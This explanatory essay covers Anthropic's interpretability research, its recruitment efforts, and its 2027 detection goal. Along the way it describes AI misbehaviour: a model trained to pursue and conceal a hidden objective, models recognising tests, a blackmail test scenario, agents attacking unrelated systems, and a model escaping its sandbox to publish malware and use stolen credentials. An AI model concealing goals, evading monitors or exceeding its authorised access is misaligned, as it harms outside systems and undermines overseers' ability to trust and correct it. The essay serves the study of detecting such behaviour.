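# Anthropic and Dario Amodei's case for scaling up interpretability research

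## What did Amodei argue, and what did he ask for?

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model when it produces an output. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay published on his own website in April 2025, Dario Amodei argued that this science was falling behind the models it studies and that many more people should work on it. Amodei is the chief executive and a co-founder of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. His argument relies on what researchers had found inside language models by then.

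### From neurons to circuits

Ordinary software does what a programmer wrote. If a food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver, someone wrote the code for tipping. The developers of a language model such as Claude instead choose an architecture, training data and a learning procedure, which adjusts billions of numbers until the model performs well. Nobody designs the mechanisms that result. Chris Olah, another Anthropic co-founder, often says that such systems are grown more than they are built. Amodei compares them to a plant on a trellis. The gardener picks the species, the water and the light, and gets roughly the intended shape, but cannot predict the exact one.

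The basic unit of these networks is the neuron, a small calculation that takes in numbers from other neurons and passes on a number. The numbers a model computes while processing an input are called its activations. An obvious way to study a model is to record which inputs make a particular neuron produce a large number. Between 2014 and 2020, researchers tried this on image models with some success. They found neurons that responded to wheels and others that responded to cars, and saw that a car neuron used the output of wheel neurons just below it in the network. This branch of the field, called mechanistic interpretability, tries to identify the parts of a model's internal computation and how they work together.

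Language models turned out to be harder to interpret. Anthropic's researchers began studying them in 2021 and found some neurons with a clear meaning, but the vast majority responded to a jumble of unrelated words and ideas. Their explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons, so that a single neuron helps represent many different concepts. Concepts can share neurons with little risk of a mix-up because each has its own pattern across many neurons and only a few concepts matter to any one passage of text.

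Researchers got round this with the sparse autoencoder, a second, simpler network trained on the activations of the first. It learns to rebuild each set of activations as a sum of a few patterns from a very large dictionary. Training penalises it for rebuilding errors and for using many patterns at once. As a result, many of the patterns come to match concepts that a person can recognise, and researchers call these patterns features. Amodei mentions some quite subtle ones, including one for literal or figurative hedging or hesitating and another for genres of music that express discontent. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and used an AI system to work out what they meant. Amodei believes that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, so these features would be around 3% of the total.

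Researchers can also turn a feature up or down and watch what changes. When Anthropic turned up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the modified Claude mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations. This kind of test shows that a feature affects the output rather than merely accompanying it.

A circuit is a group of features whose interactions carry out a step of the model's computation. Amodei's example is the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The "Dallas" feature triggers a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" and "capital" together trigger "Austin". The answer doesn't mention Texas, so someone who saw only the output could only guess at that step. Anthropic had also traced circuits to see how a model plans ahead for rhymes when it writes poetry. By April 2025, though, its researchers, working by hand, had found only a small number of circuits, and they expected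 a model to contain millions.

### The argument, premise by premise

Amodei argues that many of the risks of AI result from opacity. Developers who do not understand a model's mechanisms cannot predict what it will do in a new situation, so they struggle to rule out that it will act against their intentions. They also cannot list in advance the "jailbreaks" that will trick it into giving up dangerous information. Lenders cannot use such models for mortgage assessments where the law requires lenders to explain their decisions. Amodei adds that opacity makes it hard to tell whether AI systems are sentient. He would not trust a model's own reports on this, since training might accidentally teach it to pretend to be fine.

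The premise is sound, though it holds better for some of these cases than for others. In the mortgage case, it is close to true by definition. Amodei's suggestion that looking inside models "might" let developers block all jailbreaks is speculative. That ability would also do little for models whose weights anyone can download, because, as he notes, users can remove the guardrails.

Developers mostly rely on behavioural methods, which test a model using only its outputs and written reasoning. Amodei argues that these methods are poorly suited to detecting a tendency to deceive, because a deceptive model's outputs can't be trusted. In a footnote, he compares this to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them, which he calls "not necessarily useless" but obviously unreliable.

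The argument is logically hard to fault, but in April 2025 Amodei lacked a good real-world example. He conceded that researchers had mostly got models to lie by guiding their training in somewhat artificial ways, and that nobody had evidence of a general intent to deceive people for the sake of power. He blamed opacity for this lack of evidence too, because nobody can catch a model "red-handed" without seeing inside it. He may be right, but researchers would also lack evidence if the tendency did not exist, so the lack of evidence cannot support the premise.

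Amodei offered better support later, in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had recognised some of Anthropic's pre-release alignment evaluations as tests. Anthropic's interpretability team had also altered a test model's internal state so that it treated its situation as real rather than as an evaluation, and its behaviour became more misaligned. This is fairly direct evidence that good behaviour in a test can mislead.

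The third premise is that success is within reach. Amodei wrote that he felt "on the verge of cracking interpretability in a big way" because of the results on circuits and an exercise in which Anthropic teams searched for a fault that colleagues had planted in a model.

This is the weakest part of the argument. The evidence consists of a few per cent of the features in one model, a handful of circuits and one exercise with a planted fault, and Amodei admits to a gap between "abstract theory" and "practical value". Finding some mechanisms does not show that the same methods will reach the rest, and a harmful tendency could sit in the part that nobody has mapped. Two leading teams have since turned away from the most ambitious version of the project. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Smith, Neel Nanda and other members of Google DeepMind's team described a pivot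 from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to more immediate problems. A year later, Lindsey (2026) announced a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Both teams still think it useful to look inside models, so their moves count only against the goal of a complete map.

Amodei also argued that time is short. He wrote that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. By this he means AI systems that outdo Nobel Prize winners in most fields, work on their own for days or weeks and run as millions of copies. He considers it "basically unacceptable" for people to have no idea how such systems work. The April essay supports the date only by referring to his earlier writing. He gave his reasons in January 2026, writing that AI systems get predictably better as developers add computing power and training tasks, and that AI now writes much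 of the code for its successors.

The premise with the least support in the original text has held up best. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI.

From these premises Amodei concludes that interpretability is in a race with the intelligence of the models, and that people should help it along.

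### Two timetables

Amodei's April 2025 essay gives two different dates for interpretability, one of them as a prediction. He would "bet strongly" that, on its current trajectory, the field will have a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. He calls this a true "MRI for AI", a checkup that would very likely find many kinds of problems, from tendencies to lie or seek power to weaknesses against jailbreaks, and describe the model's overall cognitive strengths and weaknesses.

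The other date, 2027, is Anthropic's target for reaching the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems." The MRI for AI is part of the bet, which has a different date, so it is wrong to report that Anthropic promised one by 2027.

The target is the more modest of the two, because a tool could meet it while missing some problems and without explaining the ones it detects. It is hard to say how much more modest, because Amodei does not define "reliably", "most" or "model problems", and he does not list the problems, so no one can calculate what share a tool detects. A tool that catches familiar faults in a laboratory exercise would meet the target as worded, and so would one that catches faults nobody has thought of, though the second would be a far greater achievement.

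The longer timetable also gives a sense of how much the research would have to speed up. If the MRI would take five years at the old pace and very capable AI arrives at the end of 2027, the field has to move almost twice as fast. If the MRI would take ten years and the AI arrives at the end of 2026, the field has to move about six times as fast. Amodei does not make this calculation, and the essay does not show that extra researchers could speed up the work that much. He does say that the race is "not an all-or-nothing matter", because every advance improves the odds of spotting a problem.

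### The requests

Amodei mostly asks for more people to work on interpretability, and he urges AI researchers in companies, universities and nonprofits to do so directly. He says it is an ideal time to join because the circuits results have opened many research directions at once. He thinks the field gets less attention than the stream of new models but is arguably more important. He says Anthropic is "doubling down" on interpretability and also investing in start-ups in the field.

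Amodei encourages Google DeepMind and OpenAI, two of Anthropic's main competitors, to allocate more resources to interpretability. He says Anthropic will try to turn it into a business advantage, especially in industries that put a premium on explaining decisions, and that rivals who dislike the prospect should invest too. This may be a shrewd way to persuade competitors, but it makes his motives harder to separate. The essay warns of a danger to humanity, but in places it also promotes a product advantage, and it advertises open positions on Anthropic's own team.

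Amodei tells academics and independent researchers that interpretability resembles basic science and that much of it can be done without a huge computing budget. He thinks neuroscientists especially should consider it, because data is much easier to collect from artificial networks than from brains. In a footnote, he complains of cultural resistance in universities and cites reports that a major machine-learning conference rejected a very popular workshop on the subject on what seemed to be pretexts. He says "we need many more" such researchers, but doesn't say how many or what work they should give up to join the field.

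The first of Amodei's two requests to governments was a light rule requiring AI companies to publish their safety and security practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He opposed making companies carry out an "AI MRI", reasonably arguing that the practice was too immature for anyone to know what a law should require.

The second is export controls on advanced chips to China. Amodei thinks that well-enforced controls could give the United States and its allies a lead of one or two years, and that they could use part of this lead to get interpretability ready before they build the most powerful systems. If China catches up, he expects geopolitical pressure to make any slowdown impossible.

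Amodei half acknowledges a difficulty with this in his last footnote. To use a lead, the companies that hold it have to slow down. He doubts that they would, even within democratic countries, and compares the attempt to "trying to stop a freight train with your toe". He writes that only truly compelling evidence of danger might make a slowdown possible, and that interpretability is the most likely source of such evidence. If he is right, the field needs extra time to mature, but companies are unlikely to slow down until it has already matured a good deal and can provide that evidence.

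### Why not train on what interpretability finds?

A footnote in the essay discusses how developers should use the results. Developers fit a model to a training set of examples, then measure its performance on a separate, held-back test set. If the test examples leak into training, a high score no longer means much.

Amodei applies this to alignment, the effort to make a model's aims match what its developers intend. The usual methods serve as the training set. They include reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer, and Anthropic's constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow written principles. These methods might produce a model that is aligned, or one that only appears to be. He argues that interpretability should serve as the test set, providing a check uncontaminated by training.

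Developers should be very hesitant to train a production model directly on interpretability results, for instance by penalising it whenever a feature linked to deception becomes active. This rewards any change that keeps the feature inactive. The model might become honest, or its deception might take a form that the tool no longer detects, and developers could not use the tool to tell which had happened. Even if developers only look at the results and then adjust the training, each round passes a little information about the test into the training process, so they should not do this too often in a single production run.

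This somewhat weakens the medical comparison. Amodei describes a doctor who scans a patient, prescribes a drug and scans again to follow the treatment. Unlike an illness, a model in training might in effect adapt to the scans, making each one slightly less useful than the last.

### What Amodei has said since

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei lists interpretability as the second of four defences against what he calls autonomy risks, the danger that AI systems act on their own against human interests. The other three are better training methods, monitoring of models in use with public disclosure of problems, and coordination through industry and law. Amodei devotes four paragraphs to interpretability in the essay, which Kahn (2026) describes as 20,000 words long.

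Interpretability could in principle let developers work out why a model behaves as it does and what it would do in situations they cannot stage. Amodei compares this to opening a clockwork watch that ticks normally and finding a worn part inside. He also reports that Anthropic had begun to use interpretability in audits of new models before release, to look for signs of deception, scheming, power-seeking or a tendency to behave differently under evaluation.

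The emphasis did change, however. In this passage, Amodei doesn't appeal for recruits or mention 2027. His near-term goal is for Anthropic to train Claude during 2026 so that it almost never goes against the spirit of its constitution, the company's document of values for the model. Interpretability is meant to check whether the training has worked. He recommends a "back-and-forth process" of improving the training and then testing for problems, a loop that his earlier footnote advised developers to use sparingly.

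In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that it was time for governments to go beyond transparency to binding regulation. He proposed mandatory third-party testing of the most powerful models, with government power to block a release, and he still wanted tighter chip controls. The tests would cover loss of control, but he did not name interpretability as a way to carry them out.

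By September he had also revised his view of the pace of AI. In the April 2025 essay he had written, "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." In *We Must Pace the Frontier* Amodei called on companies to slow the improvement of their models' capabilities, and argued that an extra year or two, if developers used it to advance alignment, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. The acceleration had persuaded him, and so had an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task. In 2025 he had expected the "smoking gun" to come from interpretability, but the evidence he cited in September was the agents' observable behavior.

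Amodei (2026) took up the subject again in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November. He wrote that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong.

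## What have Olah and Anthropic done to bring people into the field?

Chris Olah was trying to draw people into interpretability long before Amodei wrote his appeal. At first he did so mostly by publishing striking results and explaining them well. After he co-founded Anthropic in 2021, he could also offer jobs, and the company has since started a fellowship, released free software and invested in a start-up.

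### Olah's case for joining

Olah has no undergraduate degree and got his start in AI research with $100,000 from the Thiel Fellowship, which pays young people to pursue projects outside university. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed him in 2021, he helped create DeepDream at Google Brain, then one of Google's AI laboratories. DeepDream repeatedly altered a photograph to strengthen whatever patterns a neural network detected in it. The pictures were bizarre, with animal faces emerging from clouds, but they were an early way to see which patterns a network had learned to detect.

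Olah also wanted to make such research easier to learn. He helped found Distill, an online journal devoted to clear explanation. In 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, he presented the journal as a remedy for "research debt", his term for the extra work that badly explained results leave to everyone who comes later. On this view, a field can be short of people partly because it is needlessly hard to enter.

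The explanations seem to have reached newcomers. In Latent Space's *The Utility of Interpretability*, a 2025 podcast episode, the host suggested that everyone starts with Olah's blog. Emmanuel Ameisen, a researcher on Anthropic's interpretability team, agreed and named Distill as the natural next step. He had followed the field's "often beautiful papers" for some time while fine-tuning Anthropic's commercial models, and eventually changed teams. He works with Olah, so he is hardly neutral, but he is an example of someone the papers persuaded to join the field.

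By 2020 Olah was leading the interpretability team at OpenAI. In *Zoom In* (2020), he and his colleagues there pointed out that sciences have often changed course when a new instrument let people see the world at a finer scale. They proposed looking at neural networks this closely, by studying single neurons and the connections between them, and reported finding meaningful algorithms there. More speculatively, they suggested that similar features and circuits form in different networks. The article was part of a Distill series of invited short articles and critical commentary, where other researchers could add to the work or dispute it.

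Olah believed that machine learning should become more like the natural sciences and put understanding first. Biologists can't deduce the contents of a cell from first principles, so they have to look. Researchers who study neural networks in the same way have a great deal to examine, which is a reason to bring many people into the field. If similar circuits form in different networks, a finding about one model will also save work for people who study another.

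Olah complained more openly that the field was neglected in the other 2021 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*. He asked listeners to imagine that an alien organism had landed on Earth with the abilities of these systems. "Everybody would be falling over themselves to figure out how," he said. The comparison shows well how odd it was that so few people were studying the question. It is less useful to a researcher choosing between interpretability and another branch of AI safety, because it doesn't indicate what one more person would achieve.

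### Whom Anthropic wanted to hire

Olah made a similar pitch when hiring for Anthropic. In a series of posts in 2023, he asked for people with deep scientific or engineering experience who had already engaged with interpretability, for instance by replicating a published result. Most of his team had come from other careers, including physics, mathematics, biology, neuroscience and data visualisation, and he told readers not to let a lack of experience in the field stop them from applying. He also said he hoped people who found the case compelling would consider the growing number of other academic and industry groups.

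Some of his colleagues shared their own stories. One had switched from astronomy about a year earlier. Another had paused a PhD to join the team and found it hard to imagine going back. Hiring someone from astronomy adds a person to the field, which hiring someone who already studies interpretability at a university does not.

Anthropic's requirements for scientists had hardly changed by January 2026. In *Research Scientist, Interpretability*, the company asked for a strong research record "in any field" and some work on interpretability. It wanted people comfortable with messy experiments and willing to write up results even when they found nothing, and it warned applicants that "the first textbook is years away". Every member of the team writes code, designs and runs experiments, and interprets the results.

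Anthropic did change its requirements for engineers. In the January 2026 version of its *Research Engineer, Interpretability* advertisement, it asked for at least five to ten years of experience building software and some experience contributing to empirical AI research. By April, it still wanted the software experience but told applicants that "no research experience is required". It also added that it wanted engineers because "engineering and infrastructure have become a bottleneck" as the research had matured.

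The April text partly explains the bottleneck. Engineers must first collect petabytes of activations from the model and shuffle them. (A petabyte is a million gigabytes.) To train the networks that extract features, such as sparse autoencoders, they then have to keep a very large job stable across thousands of chips, much as they do when they train a language model. The researchers also need a modified version of the software that runs the model, so that they can read its activations and change them halfway through a calculation. Without it they could not turn a feature up or down and see what happens.

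Anthropic had also begun to use this research in safety audits of its most advanced models, "with real deadlines". A tool that works most of the time may be good enough for an experiment, which a researcher can rerun next week, but it is much less useful to an audit team that has to finish before a model's release.

Anthropic's interpretability team already needed engineers before 2026. After the team published its work on the features of Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, one member wrote that the paper would have been completely impossible without research engineers. In 2026, Anthropic stated this need in a job advertisement and dropped a requirement that had kept some engineers out. The advertised salary stayed at $315,000 to $560,000, the same as for scientists.

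In Anthropic's *[Expression of Interest] Research Manager, Interpretability*, the company wrote that few things could speed up its interpretability work more than great managers, but it had no manager roles open in January 2026. It directed applicants to the engineering and scientific roles, where it was "actively growing" the team. It described interpretability as one of its "core research bets" on AI safety and the team as fast-growing, but gave no headcount to show how fast.

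Telling engineers in a job advertisement that they are the bottleneck is a good way to attract applicants. But the statement is more believable because Anthropic also stopped requiring research experience, which it would have had little reason to do if enough engineers with that experience had been applying.

The advertisements are also somewhat at odds with the encouragement Anthropic's leaders and researchers give outsiders. Amodei told academics that they could do much of this work without a huge computing budget. Ameisen told Latent Space that getting into research had perhaps never been easier, since anyone can download an open model and study it, in some cases on a laptop, and the field is young enough that newcomers have few concepts to learn. The April advertisement describes thousands of chips and petabytes of data. Both accounts can be true, because studying a small model on a laptop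 is very different from auditing a commercial one. But Anthropic said the auditing work was held up, and someone who has learned the concepts on a laptop can't necessarily do it.

Ameisen argued that having the idea is often not the hardest part of research, and that the most productive people are those who can test an idea quickly, which depends largely on engineering skill. A newcomer who becomes good at running small experiments is therefore practising part of what the larger teams need.

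### The Fellows Program

For people who are not ready to apply for such jobs, Anthropic runs the Anthropic Fellows Program, which pays them to do safety research with its staff as mentors. It began as a pilot for 10 to 15 people, the first of whom were due to start in March 2025 and work for six months. Anthropic aimed it mainly at mid-career technical professionals and, much like Olah and Amodei, argued that the challenges ahead required "a broader pool of researchers". The company believed that many talented people were interested in AI safety but unsure how to move into it. Its researchers had completed about a dozen projects with outside collaborators in the previous year, which persuaded it that newcomers could speed up its work.

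By the autumn of 2026, more than 200 fellows had taken part in the programme, and Anthropic had shortened it to four months. Mentors pitch projects to the fellows, who choose one and try to produce something public, usually a paper. Over 65% of fellows have published work from their fellowship. Applicants don't need a PhD, published papers or machine learning experience, but they need to program well in Python.

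Fellows earn $3,850 a week, as Rumage reported in *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (2026), or roughly $67,000 over the four months. Anthropic also provides about $15,000 a month for each fellow's computing, so each fellow costs the company around $127,000, not counting the mentors' time. That is a lot to spend on someone who may never have trained a model, though the annualized pay is still well below the bottom of the range for a member of the interpretability team.

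Interpretability is only one of the subjects in the Anthropic Fellows Program. Mentors also supervise work on AI security, model welfare, ways of supervising systems more capable than people, and several other subjects. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), a notice for engineering students at the University of Southern California, listed five tracks for the cohort starting in January 2027: AI safety, AI security, the performance of machine-learning systems, reinforcement learning, and economics and policy. Some of the programme's growth has therefore gone to subjects that have little to do with looking inside models.

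Anthropic also recruits from the fellowship. Over 35% of fellows from past cohorts went on to work full-time on AI safety there, probably several dozen people. Anthropic says it has helped many more find safety work at other organisations. It does not break these figures down by subject, so it is unclear how many people the programme has brought into interpretability.

### Tools and money for outsiders

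In March 2025 Anthropic published its method for tracing circuits in language models. For a fellowship project, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski built a version that anyone could use. Ameisen and Jack Lindsey, another member of the interpretability team, mentored them for Anthropic. The company released the fellows' version that May with Neuronpedia, a website where people can explore the features of language models.

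The software produces an attribution graph, a diagram of some of the steps a model took to reach a particular output. The points in the diagram are mostly features that were active on the prompt, and the lines between them show how strongly one contributed to another. A user can test an interpretation of the graph by changing the value of a feature, such as "Texas" in the Dallas example, and checking whether the answer changes. Anthropic says that the graphs only partly reveal the model's steps.

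This matters for recruitment because a student no longer has to rebuild Anthropic's method before using it. However, the tools work on a set of open models, which does not include Claude. Outsiders can therefore help improve the method, but only Anthropic can apply it to its own models.

Anthropic also invested in Goodfire, a start-up that sells tools for interpreting and adjusting AI models. Goodfire's *Announcing our $50M Series A*, published in April 2025, names Anthropic among the investors in a round led by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, so Anthropic supplied only part of the $50 million. Some of the money went to people who had already worked at leading AI companies, since Goodfire, then less than a year old, had recruited from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

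Goodfire raised another $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026). B Capital, which had also invested in the first round, led this one, and Salesforce and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt took part. By then, interpretability had become a business that could raise large sums from investors with no particular stake in Olah's scientific programme.

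### Did other companies answer the call?

Amodei had urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into interpretability. Google DeepMind already had a prominent team, which changed direction in December 2025. OpenAI made the clearest new commitment, which involved the start-up that Anthropic had helped to fund.

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations would examine its models and safeguards from within the company. They are Goodfire and the evaluators Apollo Research, METR and Transluce. Goodfire's interpretability researchers will use their own platform to analyse what happens in OpenAI's models. According to the announcement text quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the main aims are to monitor and debug training runs and to improve alignment. The findings are mainly for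 OpenAI's researchers to use in improving safety, but Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thought this looked "a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI", but he was glad OpenAI was getting the help. His description seems fair, given who the main audience is. It also makes the agreement better evidence of demand for interpretability, since a company that only wanted an outside endorsement would have less use for people who debug its training runs.

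OpenAI had explored buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. OpenAI's leaders, including CEO Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while staff rushed to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. Mowshowitz relays a report that Goodfire turned the offer down because it thought it could be more valuable in another way.

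Amodei's essay probably didn't cause any of this. OpenAI presented the assessments as part of its commitments under an agreement called the White House Accord, and its interest in Goodfire grew while it was trying to explain its own failures. About a year and a half after Amodei's appeal, OpenAI did what he had asked, but the breaches are a more likely reason.

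## How close has Anthropic come to its 2027 goal?

By early December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability tools had found some problems that behavioural methods missed or could not explain. The company was still a long way from showing that these tools "can reliably detect most model problems". Its closest figure to a detection rate comes from tests on a model with one planted flaw. Automated auditors using one of Anthropic's newest tools identified the flaw about one time in seven.

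### What would count as success?

Besides leaving "model problems" undefined, Anthropic has set no detection rate and no limit on false alarms, and even the date is ambiguous.

The choice of which problems to count matters a great deal. A tool that found 90 harmless quirks but missed 10 dangerous hidden aims would still have found most of the problems. False alarms matter too, because serious problems are rare. Suppose 10 transcripts in 1,000 contain a serious problem, and a tool catches nine of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Someone then has to check about 50 false alarms to find the nine real problems.

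"By 2027" most naturally means before 1 January 2027, which is about four weeks after the interpretability team announced its new priorities. If Anthropic meant the end of 2027, it has another year.

In a fair test, outsiders would plant many kinds of flaws in some models and none in others, then count the flaws found and the false alarms on the clean models. Anthropic has run part of such a test, using only one kind of flaw.

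### One planted flaw, four teams

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* describes this exercise, which had encouraged Amodei in 2025. The flaw involved reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training by predicting which ones people will prefer. Anthropic's researchers invented 52 errors, such as favouring recipes that include chocolate, and wrote fictional documents in which reward models made them. They trained a version of Claude on the documents, then taught it to exploit 47 of the errors and to conceal that it was doing so. They held back the other five to test whether it had learned the general aim of pleasing reward models, and it exploited those as well.

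Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the hidden aim, according to *The Looming Threat of AI Misalignment and Hidden Objectives*, a summary from the United Nations University. The team that failed could only send the model messages and read its replies.

The result is a less clear win for interpretability than it appears, because the successful teams had the training data as well as the model's internals. *Methodology and findings on detecting hidden misalignment in AI models*, a set of unsigned notes on the paper, says that only two of the three successful teams were allowed to use sparse autoencoders. Unsigned notes are weak evidence, but UNU also reports that searching the training data by meaning sometimes gave similar results. Sparse autoencoders helped auditors find the incriminating documents, sometimes where a simple search had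 failed, but the experiment doesn't show that auditors needed them.

The model's outputs also gave some clues. When the original researchers had it continue a third-person description of an AI's strange behaviour, 11.4% of the samples revealed something about the reward-model errors. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the flawed model from Meta's open Llama 3.3 and found that this method almost never worked on their version once they had trained it to resist questioning. Using a sparse autoencoder that was not trained on the fictional documents, they did find a feature that was active when the model exploited the errors. In the original Llama, however, the same feature mostly responded to technical text such as chemistry terms, and they were unsure whether it would have led an auditor to the hidden aim.

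### Turning activations into text

A sparse autoencoder gives researchers a list of features that they still have to interpret. In May 2026 Anthropic published a method that produces ordinary sentences instead, called the natural language autoencoder (NLA). Kit Fraser-Taliente invented it as a member of the Anthropic Fellows Program. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how it works.

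The researchers record the model's activation, a list of numbers, at one token (a word or piece of a word), usually about two-thirds of the way through the network. They insert the activation into a copy of the model, the verbalizer, where a word would normally go. The verbalizer writes a few short passages describing the activation. A second copy, the reconstructor, estimates the original numbers from those passages alone. The description scores higher the closer this estimate is to the original.

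The researchers train the two copies together. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller reconstruction error, and the reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. They measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) ÷ (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h is the original activation, ĥ is the reconstruction and h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives a score of 0, and a perfect reconstruction gives 1. The finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8, so the text still misses 20% to 40% of the variation.

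This score doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. The two copies could in principle develop a private code. To discourage this, the researchers first train both on summaries written by another Claude model, and they penalise the verbalizer for drifting too far. They also checked for a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their order and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

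Anthropic used NLAs in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA text showed "Russian" well before the model replied, and before any plausible clue in the prompt. The researchers suspected that someone had translated the questions in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language, and they found such examples when they looked.

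In another case, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The NLA text suggested that the model had already worked out the answer before using the tool, and a circuit-tracing method supported this. References to deception appeared only when the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the discrepancy without planning to deceive anyone. Behavioural tests had first exposed the odd behaviour, and the NLA helped to explain it.

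The more worrying result concerned evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reported signs of it in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions during coding, though the model never mentioned any suspicion. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of coding problems, and under 1% on real conversations from users who had agreed to share them. Reading only the model's written reasoning would have given a misleading picture of both tests.

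These percentages are useful only for comparisons. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the whole response if even one description showed awareness, so sampling more tokens could only have raised the figures. There is good reason to think the measure tracks something real, because it fell when they steered the model away from representing its situation as a test, and it stayed level or fell when they made the prompts more realistic.

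It also missed an easy case. In one test, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. The NLA detected awareness in this test less often than the model stated it openly. The 50 tokens often fell outside the short passage where the model stated its suspicion, but even the descriptions of neighbouring tokens showed no sign of it.

NLAs also produce false claims. While Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet about a carrot, the NLA's text mentioned a white jacket that wasn't in the prompt. Broad themes are more often right than specific details, and claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more reliable than claims that appear once. But the researchers could only check claims about the prompt, not claims about what the model was "thinking", which are the ones an auditor cares about. The rate of false claims didn't fall during training.

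### Back to the planted flaw

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reused the model from the 2025 experiment, this time with AI agents as the auditors. Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA identified the hidden aim in 12% to 15% of runs. Agents without one succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any version of the experiment.

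This is a real advance, since auditors may not know which data caused a problem, and sometimes no particular data did. But the failure rate was still at least 85%, on a flaw described in a paper published a year earlier. Every run used the same flawed model, so the experiment did not measure a false-alarm rate.

The researchers also had the advantage of reading activations from just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model errors. When they read from a later layer, the text mentioned individual quirks but not the aim that connected them. An auditor facing an unknown flaw would not know which layer to choose.

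When agents could search the documents used in the first stage of training, they usually found the fictional research almost immediately, and the NLA did not improve their results. Anthropic has its own training data, so a good search may be enough to find some flaws.

The compute NLAs need is another obstacle. An NLA writes around 500 tokens for every activation it describes, and the researchers consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Many audits involve longer transcripts.

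The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in July 2026, should take much less computation to run. It estimates how small changes in a layer's activations carry through the rest of the model, averages this over many positions in a body of text, and uses the result to identify the words that an activation represents. Researchers used it to find a small, changing set of unspoken words for the concepts a model was reasoning with. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this set to the mental activity that people can describe and control, such as planning a shopping trip.

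If a model's deliberate reasoning passes through such a workspace, a monitor could look there for dangerous plans. The monitor would be less useful for detecting a tendency that operates outside the workspace or has no convenient name. The readings were also noisy. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, reported an improved version that mostly discards the sources of poor readings, and asked readers to treat the result as preliminary.

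### The tools in a real investigation

In the summer of 2026 Anthropic had a chance to try its methods on a serious problem that nobody had planted, when it discovered that several Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. It published an assessment of these incidents in September. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 was supposed to attack a fictional company and had been told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The model uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public library from which most Python programs are installed, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database.

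Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. In its first report, Anthropic largely accepted these statements and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. Amodei's warning about behavioural methods applied to that report. Anthropic later withdrew the judgement and said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote.

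However, most of the evidence that changed Anthropic's mind was behavioural. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs its tools had returned, one at a time, and the copies classified 79% as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model's output had clearly described the systems as real in about 1% of its steps. When the researchers replayed the transcript with stronger signs that the internet was real, the model mentioned that possibility more often but carried on at about the same rate. It abandoned its original route only when given an explicit message that the target was live.

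The interpretability evidence came from NLAs and from a tool that compares an activation with the average activation before a given word. This evidence "weakly suggested" that some of the model's statements were inconsistent with, or more confident than, its internal state. The investigators wrote that they trusted written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them.

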